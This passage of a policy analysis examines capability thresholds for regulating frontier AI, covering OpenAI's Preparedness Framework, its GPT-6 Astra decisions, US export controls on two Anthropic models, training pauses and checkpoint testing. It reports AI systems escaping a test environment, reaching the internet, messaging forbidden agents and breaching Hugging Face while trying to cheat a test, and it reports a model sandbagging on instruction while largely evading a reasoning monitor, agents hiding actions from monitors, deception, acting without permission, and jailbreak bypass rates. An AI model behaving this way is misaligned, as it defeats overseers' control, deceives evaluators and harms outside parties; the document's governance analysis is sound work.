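### Cost, certainty and unknown dangers

The clearest advantage of an index is its lower cost. Developers already run most of the benchmarks, and the calculation fits on one line. Tests for specific dangerous capabilities need security experts, biologists and sometimes human trials, and the testers may have to handle information that would be dangerous to publish.

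An index is also harder to dispute once it is in place. A developer can dispute whether a simulated network resembles a real one, but not whether 0.94 is less than 0.99. Much of the argument happens earlier instead, when the regulator chooses the benchmarks and the reference model. Nine of the 33 models are covered if the reference is GPT-4o but only two if it is o1-preview, and benchmark results can't show which number is right.

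The best argument for an index is that a list can omit dangers nobody has foreseen. A list made before models could work as agents, for example, might have left out self-replication. Vanschoren cautions that fixed tests may miss unforeseen harms from advanced abilities. If new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, a high score is a reason to examine a model even when nobody can say what to look for. It would not be a good reason to ban the model, because the score doesn't show what harm a ban would prevent.

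Domain triggers give a much better reason for strict measures. The regulator can say what the model did, who could use that ability and which safeguard would help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company tightened its safeguards because the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Domain triggers also spare models such as A, whose skills in mathematics and science may be entirely useful. But every domain needs a working test, and the tests for automated research and loss of control are the least developed.

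### Narrow biological models

Some dangerous models would score very low on a general index. A biological design model learns from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. It might help someone design a more harmful virus, but it can't answer an exam question in English. If it scored zero on all four benchmarks in the EU formula, its index would be −5.25, the lowest possible. Epoch AI also acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialized model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

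President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a training run at the biological threshold would cost roughly $100,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

A low threshold of this kind covers harmless models for designing medicines as well as dangerous models, but it is easier to apply than a capability test. To learn whether a model can design a dangerous virus, testers would have to judge whether its sequences would work, and making them in a laboratory could create such a virus. Testers could use harmless viruses, as Hong and colleagues did with human volunteers, and accept some doubt about whether the results carry over. A regulator could also check whether the developer trained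 the model on the sequences of dangerous viruses.

### Absolute and relative lines

An absolute threshold is fixed at one level of ability, such as being able to take over a particular simulated network, while a relative threshold moves with the best models. The AI Act's definition is relative, and the six-monthly reviews in the EU proposal would keep raising the threshold.

A relative line keeps the number of covered models manageable, but models drop out of coverage without becoming safer. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example of the line for February 2025 and thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July. If the regulator had moved the line from GPT-4o to o1-preview, seven of the nine covered models would have dropped out, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

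A relative line, which covers only the most capable models at any given time, makes sense for watching for unknown dangers, because people have used the older models long enough that any serious harm would probably have begun to show. It doesn't make sense for a known danger, since a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so after ten better models have appeared. A relative line can also be too strict, because some model is always the best, even in a year when none is dangerous.

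An absolute line, like a fixed compute threshold, covers more models every year. For a known danger this is correct, unless defenders have adapted. A network test from 2026 might be a poor measure of the danger in 2030 if companies have fixed the weaknesses it contains. The regulator would then have to raise the line because of evidence about defences, not because models had improved.

Some domain triggers that look absolute depend partly on what other tools people have. If the baseline for measuring uplift includes freely available AI models, a new model's uplift shrinks as those models improve, even though the total danger has grown. A rule based on uplift should therefore use a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with an internet search and no AI.

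### Using an index to decide which models to test

Vanschoren proposes a tiered design in which a model goes through the costly tests for particular risks only if its general capability passes a set level or its developer intends it for a high-risk domain. The general capability index can therefore trigger testing, but the restrictions depend on the test results.

In the invented example, an entry line at 55 would send both A and B for testing. A would pass all the tests, and B would fail the one on network attack. The developer of A would pay for one unnecessary round of tests but would not face restrictions. An entry line at 65 would miss B, so the regulator should set the line well below the level at which it expects danger.

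Some extra margin would probably bring in few additional models. In the EU data, lowering the line from 0.99 to 0.66, enough to allow for a ten-point error on GPQA Diamond, would add only three models to the nine already covered. The margin would create more work in biology, where a single human trial can take months, so testers might start with written questions and run a trial only if a model did well on them.

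An index will miss some specialized models, however low the entry line is. A short cyber test for every model that can write code would catch a model like B even if its other scores were poor. The regulator could also run the full domain tests on a random sample of models below the line, and lower the line if any of them proved dangerous. Biological design models would still need a separate trigger, such as a compute threshold or a rule about training data, because the general tests can't be run on them.

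## What happened when capability limits were applied to real models?

In 2026, OpenAI and the US government each restricted models within days of concluding that they might be too dangerous. OpenAI classified its GPT-6 Astra under definitions it had already published. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in an unpublished letter, so outsiders could not tell which ability had crossed a limit or what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted.

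### How OpenAI ties safeguards to capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three fields. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

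| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
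| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Acts as a superhuman AI researcher, or sustains progress at five times the speed of 2024 |

A High model needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The 2025 framework does not specify those safeguards, and it tells OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has done so.

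The High level for biology compares a model's help with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But most of the definitions rely on words such as "meaningful", "many" and "hardened", without setting a numerical threshold for test results.

### When tests can't rule a danger out

A framework also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. A developer could treat a model as safe until tests prove that it has a dangerous ability, or as dangerous until tests rule that ability out.

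Under the earlier example limit of one network takeover in ten runs, a model that fails all ten of its test runs could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. If testers must prove that the model exceeds the limit, the developer can release it after these ten failures. If the developer must rule that out, the restrictions apply until the model has failed 29 runs in a row. A model that succeeds 5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would have about a 23% chance of failing all 29. Requiring developers to rule out a breach therefore restricts some models that are under the limit, but it gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly.

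OpenAI used the precautionary rule when it assessed Astra's biological abilities. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and counted every refusal as a correct answer, because a refusal might hide an ability. Astra passed the warning level on three tests, but would have passed it on only two if OpenAI had counted refusals as failures. On the test that made the difference, Astra scored 90% with refusals counted as correct and 63% with them counted as failures, and the warning level was 80%. OpenAI treated the model as High and acknowledged that laboratory trials with people might later change that conclusion.

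Ruling out an ability becomes harder if a model can hide it. When OpenAI told Astra to answer dangerous-knowledge questions badly and conceal that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught the older GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concluded it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

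### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that label as a precaution, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model's successors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High.

In early August, a few days of tests on OpenAI's unreleased Astra model produced much stronger results. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out" Critical abilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, monitored everything the model did as an agent for dangerous actions, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules.

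OpenAI did not say that Astra had reached Critical until 1 September, but the precautions had begun 25 days earlier because the company had reversed the burden of proof. A rule that required proof first would have left Astra under weaker controls for most of August, while OpenAI was testing how well the model could attack computers.

### A Critical model on general release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after classifying it as Critical. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if the company judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Most customers got a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers could use more of the model's abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to other vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

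In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an exploit, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. On simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their own defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The restriction therefore limits what customers can get from the model, but the model on OpenAI's servers still has its full ability.

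The safety of such a release depends on the barrier between the two versions. Astra refused 91.5% of test prompts designed to trick it into giving prohibited cybersecurity help, so about one in twelve got past the model's own training. OpenAI also filters requests and answers, and four outside companies found no way around the combined safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the filters might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

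### Who decided and who checked

OpenAI made every binding decision about Astra and didn't need any outside body's approval. Under its framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The group and senior leadership both judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

Outside testers' evidence alone would not have put Astra at Critical. The security company Irregular found serious weaknesses but no way into fully hardened targets, which left the main condition unmet. OpenAI's own experts supplied the missing evidence by watching Astra break into a hardened browser and an operating system. They withheld the products' names to protect users while the makers fixed the flaws, a sensible precaution that also kept outsiders from repeating the tests.

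OpenAI took the stricter reading of its own definition. The Critical level requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. To avoid the label, OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not many. Astra's case is good evidence that a developer can apply a vague limit against its short-term interest, but weak evidence that other developers would.

The procedure may also be changing. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations,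 though the post covered a wider set of decisions, from training to release.

Some of this now overlaps with law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's statute and the EU's code of practice. But the company still defines High and Critical itself and can change those definitions.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

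Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous cybersecurity help. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had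 sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review called it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls were designed for goods, software and technical data sent abroad. They can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export". It is less clear whether they cover a customer who types questions to a model on an American server. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers the government's authority here unsettled.

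On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners during the same period.

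### Three accounts of the trigger

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie reports that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive.

Others dispute that account. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a security researcher who saw the work and regards it as ordinary defensive research. It also cites a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by distillation. Anthropic says the government never raised this with the company.

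Each account implies a different remedy. If the safeguards had failed, Anthropic could fix the classifier. If a hostile group had gained access, Anthropic needed to find and remove those users. If the government thought the model's abilities were too dangerous for any foreigner to use, neither step would be enough. Officials already knew a good deal about the model because Anthropic had worked with them for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards. The model had not changed in the three days since the launch, so new information about safeguards or users is the likelier explanation. Outsiders could not confirm this because the letter was unpublished.

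### New danger or any danger

Hoefer distinguishes two theories a government might use to decide which models to restrict. It could restrict a model only if the model adds substantially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is.

Anthropic's defence relies on the first theory. The company gave the task of exploiting the flaw to eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If these tests are right, restricting Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, because an American export order could not stop them from using Kimi. Under the second theory, the same results might justify restricting all eight models too.

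Anthropic had an interest in this result. It also says the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that the company's safeguards were very strong. Anthropic's tests cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, not everything the underlying model can do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

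There is also a good argument for the second, broader theory. Once an ability has spread, a government can't take it back, and waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. The theory is also easier to administer, because officials can test one model without knowing what every other model in the world can do. Hoefer expects agencies to be drawn to it for this reason, whether or not it is the better theory. He points out that CAISI already tests frontier models under agreements with the major developers. There is still no published rule for which findings lead to which restrictions.

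### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about bypasses and misuse, and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

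None of these terms came from a rule that another company could read in advance. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That sounds like a licensing system, but a developer with a similar model could not know whether it needed a 99% block rate, a set of promises or both. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

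### The compute-based rule the government already had

The Commerce Department had written a very different export rule for AI models in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. According to a summary on Mondaq, the rule required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more, counting later fine-tuning. The department would normally refuse licences for countries outside an approved list. It believed no existing model had reached the threshold.

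The rule exempted published weights, since nobody can restrict the export of something anyone can download. It also exempted an unpublished model if some open-weight model was more powerful. This second exemption follows the first of Hoefer's theories, that there is little point in restricting what adversaries already have. But the rule measured power by the number of training operations, so it could exempt a very capable, efficiently trained model because a weaker open-weight model had used more compute.

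| | Rule of January 2025 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Unpublished models at or above 10^26 operations, with exemptions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What it restricted | Export of the weights | Any access by foreign nationals |
| Where a developer could read it | A published regulation, open to public comment | A private letter to Anthropic |
| How to know in advance | Count the training operations | No published test |
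| Way out | A licence or a listed exemption | Negotiation |
| Outcome | Not enforced, as of June 2026 | Lifted after 18 days |

The 2025 rule was far more predictable, but it would probably not have solved the government's problem with Fable 5. Anthropic's foreign customers used the model over the internet and never received its weights. A model's training compute also stays the same when someone finds a way around its safeguards. And by the time of the Anthropic order, according to Reddie, the department was not enforcing its controls on model weights. The department went from a published rule based on compute to an unpublished decision about two models, without trying a published rule based on capability.

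### Attempts to supply a standard

Anthropic has begun drafting part of the missing standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. The score would help a company decide how fast to respond, but the draft does not specify what score would justify a government order.

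Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, cited the same episode when he promoted his AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to the Hungarian news site Mandiner, he said the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to keep the Anthropic models from the public temporarily. His bill would require AI companies to report incidents to the government and prepare a graded response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. It would give the government a clearer way to learn about an emergency, but it selects systems by training cost and revenue, so it would leave open which abilities are too dangerous to release.

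OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits at the start of December. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set capability level. OpenAI would base the levels mainly on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's loss, so it falls as the model gets better at predicting text.

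This would give the limit a number, unlike the phrase "many hardened systems," but perplexity, like loss, is less directly related to harm than a cyber test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because those scores depend on the company's internal code. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

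## Can a capability limit restrain training, or only deployment?

One objection to capability limits is that they can control what people do with a dangerous model but can't stop anyone from making it. Testers can measure a capability only in a model that already exists. If a law prohibits models that can take over a company network, nobody can know that a developer has broken it until the developer has built such a model. Under a compute cap, however, the developer can stop training just short of the limit.

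Scher and colleagues want to halt training before dangerous systems exist, partly because a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running would force governments to control inference as well as training. That requires more intrusive monitoring. If the model can also do AI research, it may find more efficient training methods that offset restrictions on hardware.

The objection, however, depends on the legal limit being set at the level of ability where the danger begins. If the limit is far enough below that level, the first model to cross it is not yet dangerous, and the developer can stop there. A capability limit could then restrain training, as long as someone tests the model often enough along the way.

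### Dangers before release

A developer can lose control of a model it never releases, because a thief who copies the model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, Anthropic accepts that it may one day face the world's best-resourced attackers. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible in the next year or two, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

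Developers also use models internally before they have finished checking them. One of Anthropic's archived goals allowed an executive to approve temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete, and Anthropic expected that the executive usually would. The audit had to follow within a reasonable time. Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026.

Even training and testing can cause harm, because models now act on real computers while they learn. Developers try to contain them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox's limits, but a newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

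### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards to test how well it could attack software.

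The problems had begun during training. On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents that it was not supposed to contact, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. They fixed the faults they knew about and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

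The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

A limit that takes effect at release would never have applied to this model. OpenAI's capability levels would have helped little, because the framework requires no safeguards at the High level until release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparable model, was only at High. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as areas for further research, and these areas have no High or Critical levels.

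The test itself led to the harm, so a law that requires developers to measure dangerous abilities also has to specify how securely they contain the model during testing. But the incident doesn't prove that measurement always comes too late. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that unauthorized communication and probing of its systems had become more common as the run went on. Someone looking for this behavior could have stopped the run before July. However, the review used monitors that OpenAI had improved with hindsight, and earlier versions might have missed some of the behavior.

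### Testing at checkpoints

A regulator could require a developer to test checkpoints at set intervals and stop the run once a score reaches the legal line. The model keeps improving between tests, so it can overshoot the line before anyone finds out. Suppose its score on some dangerous ability rises by 6 points each time training compute doubles. If compute grows by a factor of k between tests, the score rises by

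6 · log₂(k)

points. Testing at every doubling therefore limits the overshoot to 6 points, and testing at every quadrupling limits it to 12.

The tests are also imprecise. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 80 and a result can be wrong by up to 4 points. With a test at every doubling, the limit has to be 80 − 6 − 4 = 70, because a model that scores just under 70 might really be at 74 and could gain another 6 points by the next test.

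| Test after each | Largest rise between tests | Legal line | Compute at the line, as a share of compute at the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% increase in compute | 0.8 points | 75.2 | 57% |
| Doubling | 6 points | 70 | 31% |
| Quadrupling | 12 points | 64 | 16% |

As the last column shows, a developer that tests at every doubling would have to stop after using less than a third of the compute that would make the model dangerous. Testing after every 10% increase allows a longer run, but it takes about seven tests per doubling, and the 4 points of measurement error remain. At that stage, a more accurate test would help more than additional tests. Real measurement errors can be large, as METR's time horizons show.

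### When checkpoints give too little warning

The calculation fails if an ability appears suddenly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It adds that some other change could conceivably alter the risks over a threefold increase or less. Tests at every fourfold increase might then find no sign of an ability at one checkpoint and find it fully developed at the next. Success on a long attack can also jump between checkpoints even when the model improves steadily, as in the earlier 50-step example.

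Slow tests are another problem. The training run in the earlier example lasts four and a half months. If testers take a checkpoint halfway through and need eight weeks to get a result, as in the laboratory trial with novices, the run will have used 91% of its planned compute by the time they finish. In the invented example, the score will have risen by another 5 points. The regulator could make the developer pause training during the test, which would leave 25,000 chips idle or doing other work, or it could lower the line by 5 points.

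Post-training can add much more. If one technique is worth 5 to 30 times more training compute, as Epoch AI estimates, it adds 14 to 29 points in the invented example. If testers examined only the raw checkpoint, the line would have to fall from 70 to between 56 and 41. They can avoid most of this drop by post-training each checkpoint before testing it. OpenAI planned something similar in its first framework, according to a summary titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. The company would fine-tune models for dangerous abilities and then test them with and without safeguards.

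A model that passed every test during training could still exceed the capability limit a year later because someone invented better methods or tools for using it. A limit on training can't prevent this unless it has a very wide safety margin, so the regulator would have to test the model again after release.

### Company commitments to stop training

Companies have promised versions of this system since 2023. OpenAI's first framework required tests for dangerous abilities at least once for every doubling of effective compute. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, praised it for setting separate thresholds for deployment and further training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three company policies that provided for tests before deployment, during training and afterwards, and set conditions for halting development.

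Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause development. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels, each with its own security and safety measures. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the measures in place before a model reached the next level. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said this could require the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

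Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped the pledge to pause. An Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

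The pledge was never as firm as it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who pushed for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. In the old text, Anthropic warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A voluntary limit on training becomes harder to keep as competition increases, and the company bound by the limit can also rewrite it.

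According to InfoCom, Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, without a pledge requiring it to do so. The company said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. The delay may have been as useful as one required by the old policy, but outsiders had no published rule they could use to predict it.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI interrupted training twice in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. Its reasons were the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

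OpenAI also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This capability-based rule applies during training, but a pause depends on bad behavior, so a model that became much more capable and behaved well would not trigger one.

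The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models 11 days into the pause, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

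Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

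Both times, OpenAI stopped until it was satisfied with its safeguards and then went back to training more capable models, so neither pause capped its models' capabilities. The company itself decided when to stop and what would justify starting again. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt frontier training at short notice, which a regulator would need it to do, but weaker evidence that developers would stop for long or because of a model's capabilities alone.

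OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra restricted training even less. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning and future versions of GPT-6.

### Safety cases

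On 29 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning and described safety cases as its long-term aim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, including training and fine-tuning.

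A rule that requires a safety case can take effect before a dangerous ability exists, because the developer can't continue training until it has explained why the next stage is safe. The regulator doesn't have to find the ability first and then order a halt. But the explanation has to cover a model nobody has tested, so it depends on a forecast, and forecasts of particular abilities are unreliable. A developer could reduce this problem by writing a new case at each checkpoint that covers training only up to the next one.

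OpenAI's guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend that developers track whether models recognize tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition would block further work. Subject to a safety analysis, developers would also have checkpoints from frontier runs attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses before the finished model does. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

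By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. The reviews apply most clearly when a model changes stages, but a model could become much more capable while still in the research stage, as the model behind the Hugging Face breach did.

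Outsiders are starting to see checkpoints too. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors can get checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged, which was access equal to an employee's.

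The company still decides whether training continues. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the board committee that oversees it supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases.

OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits, published on 30 November, would also apply before a more powerful model exists. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. Unlike the other tests, perplexity takes very little time to calculate on a fixed set of text, so developers could check it many times a day and stop a training run almost exactly at the limit. The objection that testing comes too late therefore has little force for perplexity, although perplexity is still only loosely related to harm.

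### The EU AI Act before release

The EU AI Act does little to restrain training. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before a model reaches the market are generally outside its scope. The Act's duties might therefore not cover an accident in a developer's own test environment.

OpenAI takes a similar view of its duties. The governance framework it wrote for the EU and California rules applies its risk assessment to models deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. That exception is relevant to the July breach, but the model involved was still being tested, and OpenAI had no plan to release it.

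The EU AI Act's compute threshold can apply earlier, during training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission may know about a large run before it ends, but the notice doesn't give it the power to stop the run.

### What a binding limit on training would need

MIRI's draft treaty comes closest to a capability limit that an outside authority could enforce during training. The treaty's authorities would have to approve each run above the monitoring threshold, and could pause one that showed worrying capabilities. Inspectors would check that the developer used only approved methods, which would make a sudden jump in capability less likely. The power to pause applies only below the treaty's compute cap, at a scale where MIRI expects few surprises.

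| Limit | Effect on training | Effect on use | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that takes over a test network | None | Blocks release | Regulator |
| EU AI Act | Notification | Duties once the model is on the market | European Commission |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Safeguards required | Safeguards required | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fell behind | Pause if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic |
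| MIRI's power to pause | Stops a monitored run | None on existing models | Treaty authority |

A legislature that wanted a capability limit to restrain training would have to give someone outside the company the right to test checkpoints and the power to stop a run, even if the developer never plans to release the model. The tester would post-train each checkpoint before measuring it and keep it in an environment secure enough to contain it if it tried to escape. The law would also have to specify what happens to a checkpoint that exceeds the limit. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model after the July breach, but a quarantined model can still be stolen, and the people who trained it know how to make another.

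The limit would have to bind competitors too, or developers would face the same pressure that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on capability. Companies could try to coordinate without a law, but Huijts cautions that an agreement on the pace of development might breach EU competition law if it restricted innovation or disadvantaged new entrants. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible.

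## How can a dangerous capability be defined in a statute?

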